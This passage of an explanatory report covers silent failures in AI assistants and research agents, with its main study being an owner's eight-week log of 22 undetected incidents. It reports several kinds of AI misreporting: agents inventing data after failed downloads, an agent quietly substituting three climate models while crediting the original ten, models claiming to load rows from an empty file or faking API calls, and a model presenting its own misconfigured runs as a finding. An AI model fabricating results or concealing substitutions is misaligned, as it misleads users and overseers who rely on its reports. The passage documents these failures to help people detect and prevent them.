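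Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while all the automatic indicators looked normal. They stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70% of them, often from a vague impression, such as a sense that a digest was shallow.

The unit tests found almost none of the 22, partly because the record includes only silent incidents and so leaves out any bug that a test caught straight away. The tests may therefore have prevented many other failures. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour a week to read the output. A less careful reader might have missed some of these failures, and the record would then be shorter.

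Some tests passed because they contained the same mistake as the code. One component looked for a file in three places, but in daily use the file was somewhere else. The tests had set up their folders according to the same wrong assumption, and the component ran without its filter for five days. Another 67 checks couldn't fail because they had been running empty code for months. Someone discovered this after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which didn't report the violation.

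In the most striking incident, an error message turned into a piece of industry news:

1. A note collected from the web contained a malformed character, which interrupted the writing of a request to a language model. The model's service received half a request and returned error 400, meaning that it couldn't understand it.
2. The assistant's code printed the error message as ordinary output. The script that had called this code treated everything it printed as a summary of the note.
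3. The store of summaries filled up with error messages.
4. Another model call had the job of finding themes across about 290 notes. It interpreted the messages as signs of trouble in the industry and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and no such crisis had taken place.
5. The assistant sent this analysis to its owner as part of a routine digest.

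The mistake in the second step is easy to make in a shell script. In simplified form:

```bash
summary=$(summarise_note)               # keeps everything the function prints

# inside summarise_note:
echo "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON"         # ends up in the summary
echo "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" >&2     # repaired: goes to the error channel
```

Adding `>&2`, which redirects output to standard error, was enough to stop the chain of failures. The service had correctly rejected the request, as the Copernicus service did when it rejected the surface depth. PANGAEA-GPT's agent received the Copernicus rejection as an error, whereas the assistant's model received its service's rejection as material to write about.

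A generated tool could do something similar with numbers. If a function that fetches electricity demand catches every error and extracts the first number from the error message, it would report "HTTP Error 400" as a demand of 400 megawatts.

Empty results can mislead in the same way. In the 60-day incident, a backup failed because the operating system had denied access to a disk. Some of the programs used to investigate the failure were also denied access and returned nothing, which the assistant recorded as normal. A function that treats a failed login as "no rows found" has the same flaw.

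Wu later had another model read the previous day's output, much as Amazon's monitoring agent reviews the logs of its warehouse functions. Wu's model found real problems, including an invented claim, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut off. Other checks mostly help after an incident has happened. The checks already in place could not have fully caught any of the 15 incidents that Wu re-examined, while those added afterwards would now at least partly block 13. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without an independent reviewer.

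### Invented data after a failed download

Some agents have made up data when a download failed. Kuznetsov and colleagues caught agents in two of the systems they catalogued filling variables whose names suggested climate-model output with random numbers. In another case, an agent tried every route to a cloud archive, reached a page that required payment, and then invented the data it couldn't download. A person noticed when reading the final response. The group's software now stops a run if the code shows the random-number pattern, and this rule has already been triggered.

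Substitution is harder to notice because the data is real. For one regional study, the group had selected ten climate models, three of them for their high resolution. In a follow-up session, the agent replaced those three with standard-resolution versions and still attributed the result to the ten selected models. It footnoted the smaller substitutions but not this one.

The catalogue gives no rates for these incidents. Kuznetsov and colleagues included those for which records survived, and they warn against inferring frequencies from the counts.

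*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) counted how often agents cheated in scenarios designed to tempt them. All seven models made up data in all three scenarios where the source file was empty. In one, the file had nine column headings and no rows, but Claude reported loading 2,400 rows and gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C. In seven other scenarios that called for a real API request, six of the seven models used a fake one instead.

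*PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce physics papers, found a similar pattern in several tasks. When the agents' simulation code crashed or ran too slowly, they filled the output files with fixed values or fitted curves. The files had the right format, so the made-up data was hard to detect from the files alone.

According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), Beel and colleagues examined a system that runs experiments and writes them up, and found that 5 of its 12 experiments had failed.

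| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Empty-file scenarios in which every model made up data | 3 of 3 |
| Models that replaced a required API request with a fake one | 6 of 7 |
| All runs in *SciIntegrity-Bench* that ended in failure or flawed output | 34.2% of 231 |
| Papers with wrong or invented numbers in the audit by Beel and colleagues | 4 of 7 |

The first three rows come from a form of fault injection, so they describe what models do after a fault occurs. The last row combines invented numbers with ordinary mistakes and covers only seven papers. None of the four rows gives the share of failed downloads that lead to invented data. Calculating that share would require a record of every failed download, including those the agent handled honestly.

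Counts based on the papers alone would also miss a good deal. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors tried to recognise flawed research in a balanced set of cases, where guessing would have scored about 50%. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% with the files from the work. It therefore makes sense that the review standard for *FARS* (2026), a system that produced 166 papers, calls for reviewers to compare each paper with its code, logs and raw output.

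### Current models on a research group's own tasks

Some of these incidents involved models that are now out of date. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tests newer ones on the work its own staff do. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

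A second round in November included two newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

One mistake from the October round resembles the invented platform crisis. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, but it set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent that fetched too few rows could likewise report the missing data as a fall in electricity demand.

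The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones, so their average may understate how well they would write a data-fetching function. Epoch's choice of tasks also lowers the average. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
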